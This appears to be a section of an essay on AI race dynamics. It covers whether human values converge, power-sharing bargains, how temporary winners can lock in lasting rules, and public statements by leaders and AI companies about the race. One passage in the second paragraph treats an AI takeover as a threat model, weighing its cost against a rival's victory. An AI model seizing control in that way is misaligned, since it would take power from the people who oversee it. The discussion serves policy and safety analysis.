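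Different aims don't always conflict. One group might want to turn the Milky Way into a pleasant version of ordinary life, and another might want to fill the other galaxies with as much happiness as possible. Both could get almost everything they want. Moorhouse and MacAskill think a good future is more likely to come from trades like this than from widespread agreement. But a group left with no power has nothing to trade, so these trades are much more likely if control is divided.

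Convergence would also change how bad it would be to lose control to AI. In his essay on path-dependence for Forethought, MacAskill points out that an AI system that took over would probably go on to build a civilisation of its own. Anyone who thinks this would be bad in the long run is already judging that one winner's values are worse than another's. Suppose a takeover by AI would cost a country a fraction k of the future's value instead of all of it. The largest risk worth taking is then

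0.1m/(k − 0.4m).

If the country thinks an AI takeover would be no worse than its rival's victory, k equals m, and the limit is 17% however small m is. So the hope that all humans would converge is a reason for caution only if AI systems wouldn't converge on the same aims. Moorhouse and MacAskill find convergence among humans alone less plausible than either broad convergence or almost none, because shared human preferences seem too vague to lead people to exactly the same view. Anything strong enough to make all humans agree would probably influence other minds too. Still, a takeover could kill a great many people, so few governments would regard it as no worse than losing a race.

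Moorhouse and MacAskill think most people who care about the future would do more good in other ways than by seeking power for themselves, even if different winners would want different things. Someone with a billionth of the world's power who increased it a hundredfold would still have only a ten-millionth. They could probably achieve more by slightly improving humanity's chances in the case where convergence is broad. This argument is much less convincing for a president or the head of an AI company, who might be able to raise their chance of controlling everything from 50% to 60%.

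### When a temporary say sets the next rules

A winner that soon loses power can still have a lasting influence by choosing the rules for what comes next. If a winner has a 1% chance of losing power each year, it can expect to rule for about 100 years, or 0.01% of the next million. If the rules it leaves behind have a 2% chance of lasting the full million years, they can be expected to last about 200 times as long as its own time in power.

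John Adams, later the second American president, predicted in a 1787 passage that Assadi quotes that America's new institutions "will not wholly wear out for thousands of years". He thought it vital that they begin well, because a country that set out wrongly could return to the right path only by accident. Less than 250 years have passed, so it is too early to know whether they will last that long.

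The rules could matter a great deal even if they look fair. Under simple majority rule, a majority could ban something it cares little about but a minority values above everything else. The timing of a bargain could matter too, because people who are still fairly poor might happily give up distant galaxies in return for comfort and safety now, but might want the galaxies as well once they were rich. Whoever was briefly in charge could influence the result just by choosing when to hold the talks.

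Fast progress would fit many more of these decisions into a short period in power. If technology advanced ten times as quickly, a four-year presidential term would cover 40 years of progress at today's pace. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes a hypothetical last century sped up tenfold, in which President Kennedy would have had about 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum in the Cuban missile crisis. A leader under such pressure might set lasting rules without thinking them through.

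MacAskill and Moorhouse also think some agreements to share power are possible only before an intelligence explosion. While two countries have an even chance of winning, both have a reason to promise the loser a share. Once one has won, it has much less reason to offer anything. If they can make the promise binding, they settle part of the outcome before anyone gains control, and each has less to fear from coming second.

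A winner could also try to leave as much as possible undecided. In his introduction to the Forethought collection *Better Futures*, MacAskill proposes aiming for "viatopia", a society that can guide itself towards the best outcomes even though it doesn't yet know what they are. It would probably have very little risk of catastrophe, room for many moral views, and careful ways of making major decisions. If every contender would build something like this, it would matter much less which of them won. But the winner would still have to decide whose views counted and who could change the rules.

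### Public statements about the race

Political leaders have often spoken as if the winner of the AI race would take everything. *A Theory of International AI Coordination* quotes Vladimir Putin's prediction in 2017 that whoever leads in AI "will become the ruler of the world". In September 2026, President Trump said that the winner will gain a decisive global advantage, according to *Whoever wins AI race will dominate the world* (Innocent, 2026).

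A week later Trump met technology leaders at the White House. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and letting the companies regulate themselves. That day, six companies, including OpenAI, Google and Nvidia, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits. Gan notes that the accord has no penalties and no limit on speed. Audits might make each step safer, but in Gan's model the companies would still race just as fast, because each would gain as much as before from being first.

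Anthropic's *2028* (May 2026) argues that the United States and its allies must stay ahead of authoritarian governments, and that there is only a limited time to set the conditions of the competition. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington*, Anthropic presents a choice between the United States locking in its lead in computing power and authoritarian regimes setting the rules for the AI era. Anthropic would benefit commercially if Chinese competitors had fewer chips, though that doesn't make the argument wrong.

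ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition* rejects the assumption that the contest must be decided by actions taken within a couple of years. It traces the argument to a January 2025 essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The disagreement is partly about whether a country that falls behind gets another chance. Missing a lead matters little if leads pass quickly, but if an early leader writes rules that last, even a brief lead could matter for a very long time, including after the leader loses its technical advantage.

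In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it will be safe and strong public support for it. According to Roussel and colleagues, the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, replied that an American pause would "hand an enormous advantage to China". As evidence, it cited the Chinese company Alibaba, whose chief executive had announced a plan to develop superintelligence, with more than $53 billion of investment.

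The research organisation RAND is less certain. Clark (2026) reports in *The US's superintelligence strategy* that RAND recommends keeping as many options open as possible, because nobody knows how the next phase of AI will unfold. The strategy still aims to secure an American advantage, but also includes building technology to verify international agreements. A country that doubted its lead would last could need that technology to protect its share after a rival caught up, though it might see little need for it if it expected to win.
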